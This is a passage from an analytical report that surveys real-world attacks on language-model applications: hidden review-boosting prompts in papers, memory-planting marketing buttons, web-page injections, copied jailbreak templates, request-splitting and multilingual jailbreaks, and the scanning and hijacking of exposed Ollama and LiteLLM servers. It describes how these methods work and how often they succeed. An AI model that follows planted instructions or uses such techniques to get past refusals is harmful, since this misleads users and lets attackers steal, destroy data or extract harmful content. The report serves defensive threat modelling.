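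One author planned to withdraw a paper after the discovery. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI. Some teachers do set traps like this by hiding an instruction in an assignment to include a couple of odd words, which then appear in the essays of students who pasted the assignment into a chatbot. Lin objects that a real trap would ask for something of no use to the author, whereas the hidden prompts in these papers consistently asked for praise.

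It isn't clear that the hidden prompts would have produced praise. *Publish to Perish* (2025), an early test of the wording found in real papers, reports no demonstrable benefit, because the model gave a very positive review even without the hidden prompt. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts didn't change the output when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Yet Lin also cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. That text told the model to emphasise particular strengths and play down the weaknesses, so it may simply have been better written than the one-line commands in most of the 18 papers.

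### Businesses that want recommendations

Businesses have long tried to influence search engines, and some now try to influence AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

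Most of these prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives the message as the user's own, so even a model that perfectly distinguished user messages from web page content would have no reason to distrust it.

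Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a growth hack for marketing to language models. A shop owner can install one without knowing what prompt injection is. Microsoft describes the companies as "Legitimate businesses, not threat actors". It doesn't say how often the prompts worked, only that this varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

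### Pranksters and people guarding their content

Website owners also put text addressed to AI systems on their pages, for fun or to keep them away. In April 2026, Google published results from a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive of mostly static English-language websites. Each monthly snapshot in the archive covers 2–3 billion pages.

Google filtered the pages in three stages. It searched for well-known prompt injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and had people check the results. The filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless pages, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

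What remained fell into these groups:

- **Pranks.** One page had invisible text telling AI agents to change their tone, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes as "Tweet like a bird".
- **Helpful guidance.** Some authors asked AI systems to add context to their summaries, for instance by reminding readers to check the facts.
- **Promotion.** Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. At least one prompt was so elaborate that Google thought an automated marketing tool had written it.
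- **Deterrence.** Many pages asked AI systems to stay away. One tried to lure them to a second page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.
- **Theft and destruction.** A small number of prompts tried to extract data, and several pages contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine.

Google found little sophistication even in the last group, which was mostly the work of individuals who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. But when Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, it found that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

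The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers. It could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the snapshots. The archive leaves out most social media, pages that require a login and sites that refuse crawlers. It also contains no private emails or documents, so it would miss attacks sent to an assistant that reads someone's inbox. The first filter also misses unusual wording.

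### How common are planted instructions?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and reviewed the matches to remove articles and tutorials. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

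Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the team searched the other two sources specifically for injections. The Common Crawl results include 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They came from 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. Site operators had placed about 81% of them. Comments and other user contributions, the category closest to the retailer's product reviews, accounted for under 2%.

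The team also sorted the full set by apparent aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
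| Steal secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the full set covers only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have had both kinds. Much of the "attack" in this table therefore seems to come from people trying to keep AI systems away from their own pages. This could still cause trouble for the retailer. Its assistant could look up a kettle on the manufacturer's website, follow an instruction to output random numbers that the manufacturer meant for scrapers, and send those numbers to the customer.

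Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. One appears on 1,018 hosts, about half of the total, which suggests a shared configuration rather than many people writing the same prompt independently. Some of the repetition also comes from the method, since a search for known phrases will mostly find copied prompts. Google's search has the same bias, so the two studies aren't independent evidence that attackers are unsophisticated. Both would probably miss an original, politely worded injection, such as a rival seller's sentence recommending a different kettle.

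About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays. Most of these were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page, and others were in comments and metadata in the page's code. Khodayari and colleagues describe them all as non-rendered HTML, but headers are separate from the HTML, so an application that gives its model only the page will not pass on the injections in them.

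To test whether the injections worked, the team asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial closed models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. The richer formats weren't always safer, because long pages sometimes exceeded what a model could process and prevented it from producing a usable summary.

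These rates are far below those in the Meta benchmark that Rijo cites, where simple injections at least partly succeeded 86% of the time. Most of these web pages weren't written for any particular agent, and a summariser has no tools to misuse. Khodayari and colleagues caution that they tested only one step of what a web agent does, and that a complete agent could be more or less susceptible.

### Attackers who wouldn't use the word

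Many of these people would not consider themselves attackers. An applicant who hides keywords in a CV may see it as ordinary polishing, and a shop owner who uses a plugin may see it as marketing. Someone who feeds nonsense to a scraper may see the scraper's owner as the attacker, with some justification if the site already disallowed crawling.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ranks web-based injections by intent, from playful or protective ones up to attempts to destroy data or compromise whole systems. But researchers have to guess the intent from the text. Unit 42 gives its highest severity rating to a hidden instruction to delete a database, whereas Google found similarly destructive commands and thought that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. If an agent has permission to delete the database and follows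 the instruction, the data is lost whatever the writer intended.

Intent helps predict how an attacker will behave. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker. A scammer who makes 24 attempts on one page works much harder than a prankster who pastes in a single line, and will probably adapt if those attempts fail. People with a reputation to protect may be easier to deter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden text in résumés became less common in 2025 because applicants had grown more worried about getting caught.

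However, an application can't make exceptions for people who mean well. Unit 42's article opens by telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow the commands in them. The advice is sensible, but an agent that obeys it simply because it appears on the page has the same weakness that the glasses seller tried to exploit.

It makes more sense to ask what a source should be allowed to influence. The retailer can let the assistant use a review to describe a kettle but not follow instructions in it about which kettle to recommend, whoever wrote the review. This rule still has a gap, because people can sway a model without giving it instructions. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) shows that authors can manipulate AI reviewers with visible changes to a paper's presentation, such as rewriting the abstract or strengthening the list of contributions. The study describes these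 edits as normal academic writing. A seller who learns which style of product description the assistant favours could do the same, leaving no planted command for the retailer to find.

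## How far do borrowed methods take an unskilled attacker?

An attacker who can't invent a jailbreak can copy one that someone else has written, tested and posted online. How much this helps depends on whether the jailbreak still works when the attacker finds it, and whether the attacker can use the model's answer.

### How a jailbreak spreads

Many published jailbreaks are templates with a gap for the request. The inventor writes a passage that makes a model less likely to refuse, and anyone else can paste in their own request. In 2023 the website JailbreakChat listed such templates and ranked them by visitors' votes.

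The votes were useful because most templates worked poorly. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a test of 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The models gave something other than a refusal 20–29% of the time on average, depending on the type of prompt. Only four prompts both got past refusals more than half the time across the three models and tended to draw out some detail. A newcomer who picked a prompt at random would usually have failed.

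Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used archived votes from JailbreakChat to model who copies what. They assumed that novices want anything that works and mostly come across well-known jailbreaks, while experienced users follow whatever is attracting attention. Let vᵢ be the net votes for jailbreak i (upvotes minus downvotes) and v′ᵢ the rate at which they are growing, with negative values set to zero. The probability of choosing jailbreak i is then

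novice: vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ  experienced user: v′ᵢ / Σⱼ v′ⱼ

Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The older one has 950 votes and gains one a day, and the newer one has 50 and gains 19 a day. A novice picks the older one 95% of the time, and an experienced user picks the newer one 95% of the time. Novices therefore favour the methods that developers have had longest to train against.

This is a plausible account of copying, but Piet and colleagues had no record of which visitors used which template. They also left each jailbreak out of the model until the day its votes peaked, so the model excludes the early period when only a few enthusiasts knew about that jailbreak.

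### What the drift does to detectors

Companies can screen messages with a detector, a separate program that classifies each one as a jailbreak or an ordinary request. To test how well detectors work over time, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks a day from their model, half chosen by simulated novices and half by simulated experienced users. They added 900 real examples from other sites and 19,650 harmless messages. The data covered February to December 2023.

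A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications largely solved the problem. At a false-alarm rate of one harmless message in a thousand, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained, and did as well as a detector retrained on correct labels. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still catch most of the next week's jailbreaks.

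The detector did much worse on methods unlike those it had seen. Piet and colleagues tested it on strings from the automated search of Zou and colleagues, and it caught 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer. It caught 10% for a second automated method. An alternative approach, which extracts the suspected template and tries it on ten other forbidden requests, caught 79% and 51% respectively.

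For a retailer, this means an up-to-date detector should stop most people who paste in a popular jailbreak, but may not stop an equally unskilled person who pastes in an unfamiliar one. The real figures could also be worse, because the study covers only single messages and assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

### What beginners do on their own

*Don't Listen To Me* also reports an experiment with 92 ChatGPT users, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. Each participant had unlimited attempts to make GPT-3.5 help write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

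Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and the model refused. Many then made small changes to their request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these failed too. Some novices never got past a refusal. The self-rated experts generally succeeded more often and got more detailed answers.

Most of the experts' advantage seems to have come from knowing what other people had published. Forty-one experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same keywords. A novice could have gained much of the same knowledge with a web search.

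Some novices didn't need a borrowed method. Several thought of claiming that the story would protect somebody from harm, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The researchers thought the novices' prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because the novices had fewer examples in mind. Letting participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference.

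GPT-3.5 was much easier to fool than current models, and a fake news story is a fairly mild request. The participants also rated their own expertise. The experiment is still useful because it compares real people with different amounts of knowledge on the same task, which most research on "non-expert" attackers doesn't do.

### What competitions reveal about inventors

Public attack competitions provide better evidence about people who invent attacks than about beginners. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant text in emails, code or web pages that would make an agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its reply. About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.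 Participants could see the whole preceding conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

The team found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. So one person can devise a method that many others could reuse with small changes.

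Whether a copied attack works also depends on which model it first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model they tested. Attacks that had first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but those that had first succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks didn't always work again even on the original model, so an attacker who copies one may need several tries.

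An earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a template from that contest that an attacker can reuse by replacing only the harmful task. The template worked for 45–58% of the goals on three of Google's Gemini models and 33% on two other companies' models. All of these models are now old. Gray Swan, the company behind both contests, kept running new rounds of the injection contest until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

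None of this shows how well a beginner would do. Dziemian and colleagues say their participants varied in experience, and they suspect a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters that Anthropic built to block harmful requests and answers, did survey the experience of the 405 people invited. Most had jailbroken models before, so the group was far from typical of the public.

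In autumn 2024, any adult living in the United States could enrol in a more open exercise, and 457 people did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Participants' tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers came from a wide range of backgrounds and disciplines, which hints that attackers don't need a security career, but Kennedy and colleagues give no results by skill.

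### Ordinary conversation as an attack

Some methods hardly need copying because people already use them for innocent purposes. *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) studies two of them: breaking a problem into smaller questions and asking in more than one language. Breaking up the problem can hide the purpose of a request because each question looks harmless. Using other languages exploits the fact that developers do most safety training in English.

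Chan and colleagues wrote software to act as the user. It had the target model split a forbidden request into three smaller questions, translated each into six languages, and collected the answers. It then translated the answers back into English, picked the best one for each question, and joined the three. On average across four sets of harmful requests, the share that GPT-4o answered rose from 9.2% to 55.5%. The share rose by 30 percentage points for Qwen2 and 23 for Llama 3.3, both open models.

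Splitting the request contributed far more than translating it. On one set of 200 requests, the team varied the two separately:

| Method | Requests that GPT-4o answered |
|---|---|
| Six languages, request left whole | 11.5% |
| English only, request split into three | 43% |
| Six languages, request split into three | 56% |
| Six languages, request split into five | 69% |

GPT-4o refused 81% of requests sent whole, but it refused at least one part of only 1.5% of split requests. Splitting requests also worked well in Zhang's tests on customer-service agents.

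Each step is ordinary, but with three questions and six languages, a person would have to translate and compare 18 answers. The software did this with a commercial translation service and two models that the team had trained to choose between answers. The English-only result is probably the best guide to what a patient person could achieve by typing, although software produced that result too. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study doesn't show how well newer ones would resist.

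### Choosing among 70 jailbreaks

An attacker with a long list of published jailbreaks still has to work out which one to use. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, automated this choice with software that learns by trial and error which known method suits which model. They gave it 70 known jailbreaks and tested it on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They trained the software on 9,036 requests from a collection of 11,279 harmful ones, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and measured success on a separate set of 1,239.

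The rates below are shares of requests, averaged across the 15 models:

| What the attacker sends | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 44% |
| The request with the best single jailbreak | 73% |
| The request with five jailbreaks chosen by the software | up to 97% |

The models behind the 97% figure answered 44% of the requests without any jailbreak, so many of them were not well protected. The smallest had only 270 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The figure also allows five different jailbreaks per request, and some of the gain comes from having more attempts.

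The choice of jailbreak still made a large difference on better-protected models. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the jailbreaks that worked best on other models succeeded only 6% of the time. The software found less obvious choices that raised the rate to 49% with one jailbreak per request. Someone who used only the most popular method would have concluded that the model was safe.

Shukla and colleagues also examined the effect of the attacker's wording. They used language models to rewrite simple requests in specialist vocabulary and to write new technical requests from scratch. Without a jailbreak, the tested models answered 50% of the technical requests and 39% of the simple ones. With jailbreaks, the difference averaged about 9 percentage points and reached 26 for some methods. However, the two groups contained different requests, so some of the difference may come from their content rather than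 their wording.

The "average Jane" in the study is a program, and no novice took part. Setting it up requires running several models and a judge that scores every answer. Practising directly on a commercial service would mean sending thousands of forbidden requests, which would probably get the account banned.

An attacker could avoid this by practising on a downloaded model. When the software practised on one version of Google's Gemma and attacked another twice its size, it succeeded 87% of the time, only two percentage points less than when it practised on the target itself. It did much worse against a closed commercial model, xAI's Grok, succeeding 21% of the time after practising on a small Llama model, and the results varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. That small case study is the paper's only test of a closed model, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well the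 software would do against an assistant that runs on one.

Shukla and colleagues point out that an attacker could borrow the learned preferences from published evaluations instead of practising. This is the most worrying possibility, because a novice would then need only a short list of which jailbreaks to try on which model.

### Is the answer any good?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make it less able to answer well. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the method. It also cites a study that found that many jailbroken answers were made up.

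Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax on the company's own models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, for which they knew the right answers. If A₀ is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and A is its accuracy with one, then

relative loss = 1 − A/A₀

Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 64.6% of one set of difficult science questions without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% when jailbroken, a relative loss of 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of 6%. Across all five question sets, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku and 7.7% for Opus.

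Stronger models lose less ability when jailbroken, mainly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher. Weaker models often fail to decode it, so they never reach the question. Stronger models decode it and still have enough ability left to answer. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to lose even less.

This matters for people who copy jailbreaks because all of these are fixed templates, with a mechanical encoding step for the ciphers. Someone who pastes one in should get much the same answer as its inventor. However, most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so a novice would usually get no answer.

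Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that misleads the filters, got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past them, while Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. Running the search takes expertise and many queries, but an unskilled attacker can use the resulting text without either, at least until the developer updates the filters.

The loss was much greater on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training researched biology questions using tools, nine of the jailbreaks lowered its scores by an average of 40%. Ciphers weren't the only cause, since one jailbreak without a cipher lowered the scores by 75.6%. A simple cipher lowered them by only 1.7%.

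### What a novice can do with it

Zhu and colleagues had an answer key, which a novice lacks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and reported the one with the highest accuracy. A novice who doesn't know the answer can't tell which way of asking worked best. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using a single way would lower accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks, so lacking the answer key is a modest disadvantage.

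A bigger problem is that a novice can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, and automated judges often don't check for correctness either. Chan and colleagues scored answers on whether they gave clear steps and relevant detail, after finding that these two qualities best predicted how harmful people considered an answer. They didn't score correctness, so a detailed recipe that doesn't work could still get a high score. When they replaced their trained selection models with a random choice, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 56% to 49.5%. That small drop may understate the effect of poor judgement, because the scoring can't detect the mistakes a novice would miss.

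Technical wording makes this worse. Shukla and colleagues define their technical requests as ones that take expertise to both write and understand. They had students rate a sample of these requests, and in 15% of the ratings the student considered the request harmless. In about two-thirds of those cases, the student also said they couldn't write a similar one. An attacker who uses software to write a question they don't understand is unlikely to understand the answer.

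Evidence from a hacking contest suggests that help from AI doesn't fully make up for a lack of skill. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants could use AI to solve security puzzles. Of those who said they had expertise in neither AI nor such contests, 85% completed at most one puzzle. Of those who said they knew little about the contests but a lot about AI, 91% completed several. This suggests that knowing how to question and check a model can partly replace knowledge of the subject, although participants rated their own expertise and those who knew AI well may have been more technical in general.

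These limits apply mainly to attackers who want knowledge, such as how to make a weapon or write malware. They don't protect the retailer's refunds, because a customer who attacks the support assistant needs no expertise to check whether the money has arrived.

On the other hand, general jailbreaks are a poor tool for getting refunds. Nakash and colleagues found that arguing from a company's own policy works better. The retailer should worry more about a customer who gets an improper refund with a plausible story and then posts the story online. Other customers could copy it without knowing anything about jailbreaks, and a detector trained on jailbreaks would probably miss it.

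## What do automated scanners do to exposed LLM services?

A scanner is a program that contacts one internet address after another and records what software responds. Scanners that look for LLM services search for models that will answer anyone, so they don't need a jailbreak or a plausible story. The person running the scanner can then use the model, sell access to it, or try to break into the machine it runs on.

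Most of this scanning targets the services behind an application, not a chat window like the retailer's. One target is the model server, which runs a downloaded model on a company's own machine. Ollama is a popular one. Another is the gateway, which passes an application's requests to commercial providers such as OpenAI and holds the company's access key for each provider. LiteLLM is widely used for this.

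Suppose an engineer at the retailer wants to know whether a free model could sort product reviews. The engineer installs Ollama on a rented cloud machine and changes a setting so that colleagues can connect from home. Strangers can now connect too, and Ollama has no built-in password check to stop them.

### How many models are exposed?

It is easy to expose an LLM service by mistake. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, examined the default settings of several programs used to serve LLMs. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, while LiteLLM accepts them from anywhere and doesn't check for a valid key unless its owner turns that check on. Some owners turn it on but keep the placeholder key, which attackers know to try.

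*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of exposed Ollama servers. The search engine Shodan listed nearly 20,000, while Xu and colleagues observed 152,137 over 362 days. The second count is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly and probably counts some machines more than once because their addresses changed.

### The stages of a scan

Scanner operators may start from a list of likely targets. Of the 2,793 addresses that contacted the decoy servers run by Elzer and colleagues, only 1,072 requested the front page, where a first-time visitor would normally begin. The operators of the others may have already known from Shodan or a similar service what was there.

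The scanner next checks that the model answers. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs' honeypots, which are decoy services that record attacks, received about 60,000 requests of this kind from 235 addresses. Most were greetings or single words.

The scanner then identifies the models. The easiest way is to read the list that the server publishes, and about 1,000 addresses requested it some 31,000 times. Only 57 addresses asked the model to name itself.

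Some scanners send a question with a known answer. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports that the title question kept appearing in honeypot logs at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks. Almost any model can answer it, and no safety filter would block it. Stevens interprets these requests as a search for open models: "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

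In a later stage, scanners test what the service can do beyond answering. Zenity Labs recorded prompts that asked for calculations, file listings and the system prompt. A model connected to tools is worth more to an attacker than one that can only chat, but a powerful or uncensored model may be valuable even without tools.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attackers who got into LiteLLM gateways with the default key and asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the owner's quota or move on.

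### The Ollure study

The most detailed public measurements come from Ollure, the honeypot that Elzer and colleagues built at the Technical University of Denmark. It imitates an Ollama server but has no model behind it, so it is cheap to run and gives attackers little to damage.

The team ran four copies of the decoy for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. At each location, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of what each visitor had done and could do simple sums and repeat words on request. To make the decoys convincing, the team reproduced the delays of a real server, including a wait of nearly a minute when a visitor requested a model that wasn't in memory.

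The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions. Requests for the server's version or information about its models made up 79.4%, and 19.3% were attempts to use a model. The remaining 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete one.

The prompts were mostly tests as well. About 57% were arithmetic questions, and many others asked the model to repeat a word, reverse a string of letters or return a greeting. Only 19 of nearly 56,000 prompts asked for something harmful, such as a recipe for an illegal drug.

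Elzer and colleagues also found attempts to do more than look around. The categories below overlap, and some contain harmless tests:

| Type of activity | Number recorded | What the sender may have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model or the system around it | 4,148 prompts | To identify the model, or extract instructions and passwords |
| Requests to repeat earlier text | 138 prompts | To read another user's conversation |
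| Model downloads | 3,832 requests from 45 addresses | Mostly to test permissions |
| Downloads of models altered so that they don't refuse | 501 requests | To get an uncensored model on somebody else's machine |
| File locations in place of a model's name | 55 download requests | To reach passwords and keys on the server |
| Web addresses in place of a model's name | 41 requests | To make the server contact another machine |
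| New models under the names of official ones | 29 requests | To test permissions, or deceive the server's users |
| A model rewritten to ask its users for money | 27 requests | Bitcoin donations |

The decoys also received commands to install cryptocurrency mining software, prompts designed to exhaust the server, and requests to use tools that read or write files.

Only some of the 4,148 questions in the table are prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, some of which are in French. Others politely ask which model is running. All the questions together use only 72 different wordings. An exposed model server may also have no developer instructions to override, so a bare injection often gets the attacker nothing more than a plain request would.

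### What the counts measure

The total of 290,887 requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of the total, while a typical address sent a decoy two or three. The busiest decoy logged more than seven times as many requests as the quietest, although all four imitated the same software.

Other honeypots show the same concentration. Zenity Labs found that two addresses had sent about 44,000 greetings between them, and that one of them had tried 40 different keys while doing so. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise logged 91,000 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Enterprise Security Tech, two addresses accounted for more than 80,000 of those sessions in eleven days. Threat modellers should therefore treat scanning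 as close to certain for any exposed server, but they can't use these totals to estimate how many people are behind the scanning.

Counting addresses isn't much better, because one person can use many addresses and several people can share one. In the Ollure study, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few groups scan on a large scale or large-scale scanners spread their work over many addresses.

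Some of the traffic comes from legitimate scanners such as Shodan, Censys and academic researchers, whose first requests look much like an attacker's. Zenity Labs found that other security services had already flagged nine of its ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. This supports its view that much of the scanning is hostile, but doesn't establish what each visitor intended.

### What a decoy without a model can't show

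Ollure records attempted attacks but can't measure how often they would succeed. It never returns a requested file, even if a real server of the same version would return it, and it has no model whose behaviour an injection could change.

The decoy's replies also affect what visitors do next. Someone whose scanner gets a correct answer to a sum may come back with real work, such as a long coding task, but a canned reply to that task would end the visit. The decoys received 1,536 requests to reverse strings of letters, almost all different. A modern model would get many of these right, but Ollure had no general way to answer them. Some scanners may therefore have identified it as a fake, in which case the study underestimates how much people use the models they find.

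Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection and nobody using the decoys to attack other people. The absence of indirect injection was almost inevitable, since such attacks require an application that fetches outside content. The absence of attacks on other people is more informative, but attackers may simply not have bothered to assign work to a server that couldn't do it.

### Attacks on the server and attacks on the model

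An attack on the server exploits flaws in ordinary software and doesn't involve the model. For example, when a visitor supplies a file path in place of a model's name, a vulnerable server may open that file. Websites face the same kind of attack, and an update that fixes the faulty code stops it.

Gateways are attractive targets for these attacks because they hold keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 3,000 attempts to make LiteLLM send its keys to a machine the attacker controlled. The attempts came from more than 20 addresses and exploited a flaw that an earlier fix had failed to close. Attackers began trying another LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure in April 2026. If the retailer ran such a gateway, an attacker could steal the key for every model provider it used without messaging the support assistant.

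Wiz watched attackers exploit a LiteLLM function that tests a connection to an outside tool. The function ran whatever command the connection settings contained. Attackers supplied one that installed mining software and then returned a valid response, so the test appeared to succeed. Others searched the running program's memory for LiteLLM's master key, which wasn't stored in a file. Whoever wrote that attack had to understand LiteLLM well, but the people using it may only have run a finished tool.

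An attacker can target the model through the text it receives, and can reach the server if the model has tools. In a variant that Wiz calls blind prompt injection, the attacker sends an agent an instruction to contact a particular internet address, without knowing whether the agent has a tool that can do so. The attacker monitors the address because the agent's reply may not show whether the attack worked. If a connection arrives, the agent has followed the instruction and can run commands. Software can test thousands of agents this way, using a different address for each one to record which agents followed the instruction.

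Wiz reports attacks of this type against four kinds of AI software, and some of the attacks installed mining software on the machine. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely one from the commands that ran and from published techniques. Prompt injection is a plausible explanation, but an ordinary software flaw could have left some of the same traces.

The third possibility is that the attacker uses the server without exploiting a flaw. If the engineer's server answers everyone, its software allows strangers to give it work. This is LLMjacking, and updating the software won't prevent it.

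### The market for stolen access

People who run scanners can sell access to the models they find instead of using them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain with three stages. Automated scanners find exposed services. A second set of machines then tests placeholder keys, lists the available models and checks the quality of their answers. Finally, an online marketplace sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

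The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, on average. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operation either reads the results of services such as Shodan or runs its own scanners. They have stronger evidence linking the testing to the marketplace, because the two shared a block of internet addresses.

These findings come from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack. Its honeypot recorded 35,000 sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel attribute these sessions to several attackers and give no separate total for this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different campaign, which was looking for servers that connect models to tools such as databases and file systems. They found no confirmed connection between that campaign and this operation.

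Attackers can also get LLM access without finding an exposed server. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises a Google report on thefts that Google's investigators handled. The thieves got in with stolen passwords or with keys that programmers had accidentally published alongside their code. In several cases, they then switched on LLM services that the victim had never used. A company can therefore suffer LLMjacking even if it has no LLM application, and a threat model that covers only one application would miss this risk.

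Large losses can build up before a weekly bill shows them. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. One thief made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second.

Resellers combine stolen keys behind a single gateway, so customers may not notice when one key stops working. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and ran up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim. Covering that bill would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions. Google's figures come from incidents serious enough for companies to call in investigators, so they don't show what a typical theft costs.

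Buyers of resold access may not get the model they paid for. The Ollure decoys received 172 sets of instructions telling the model to pretend to be a different, more capable one, possibly because resellers were passing off whatever model they had found as a premium one.

### Attack agents on borrowed models

Attackers can also use an exposed model to attack other people. They run the harness (φ and ψ in Ruan and colleagues' notation) on their own machine and use the exposed model (M) only for the steps that need one.

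Because the harness resends the agent's instructions, tools and history with every call, a honeypot can record the whole plan. In March 2026, Zenity Labs caught three outsiders pointing their own agents at its decoys:

- One sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, a tool that searches for security weaknesses automatically. They told it to work for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, and aimed it at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was supervising. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt.
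- Another supplied definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target.
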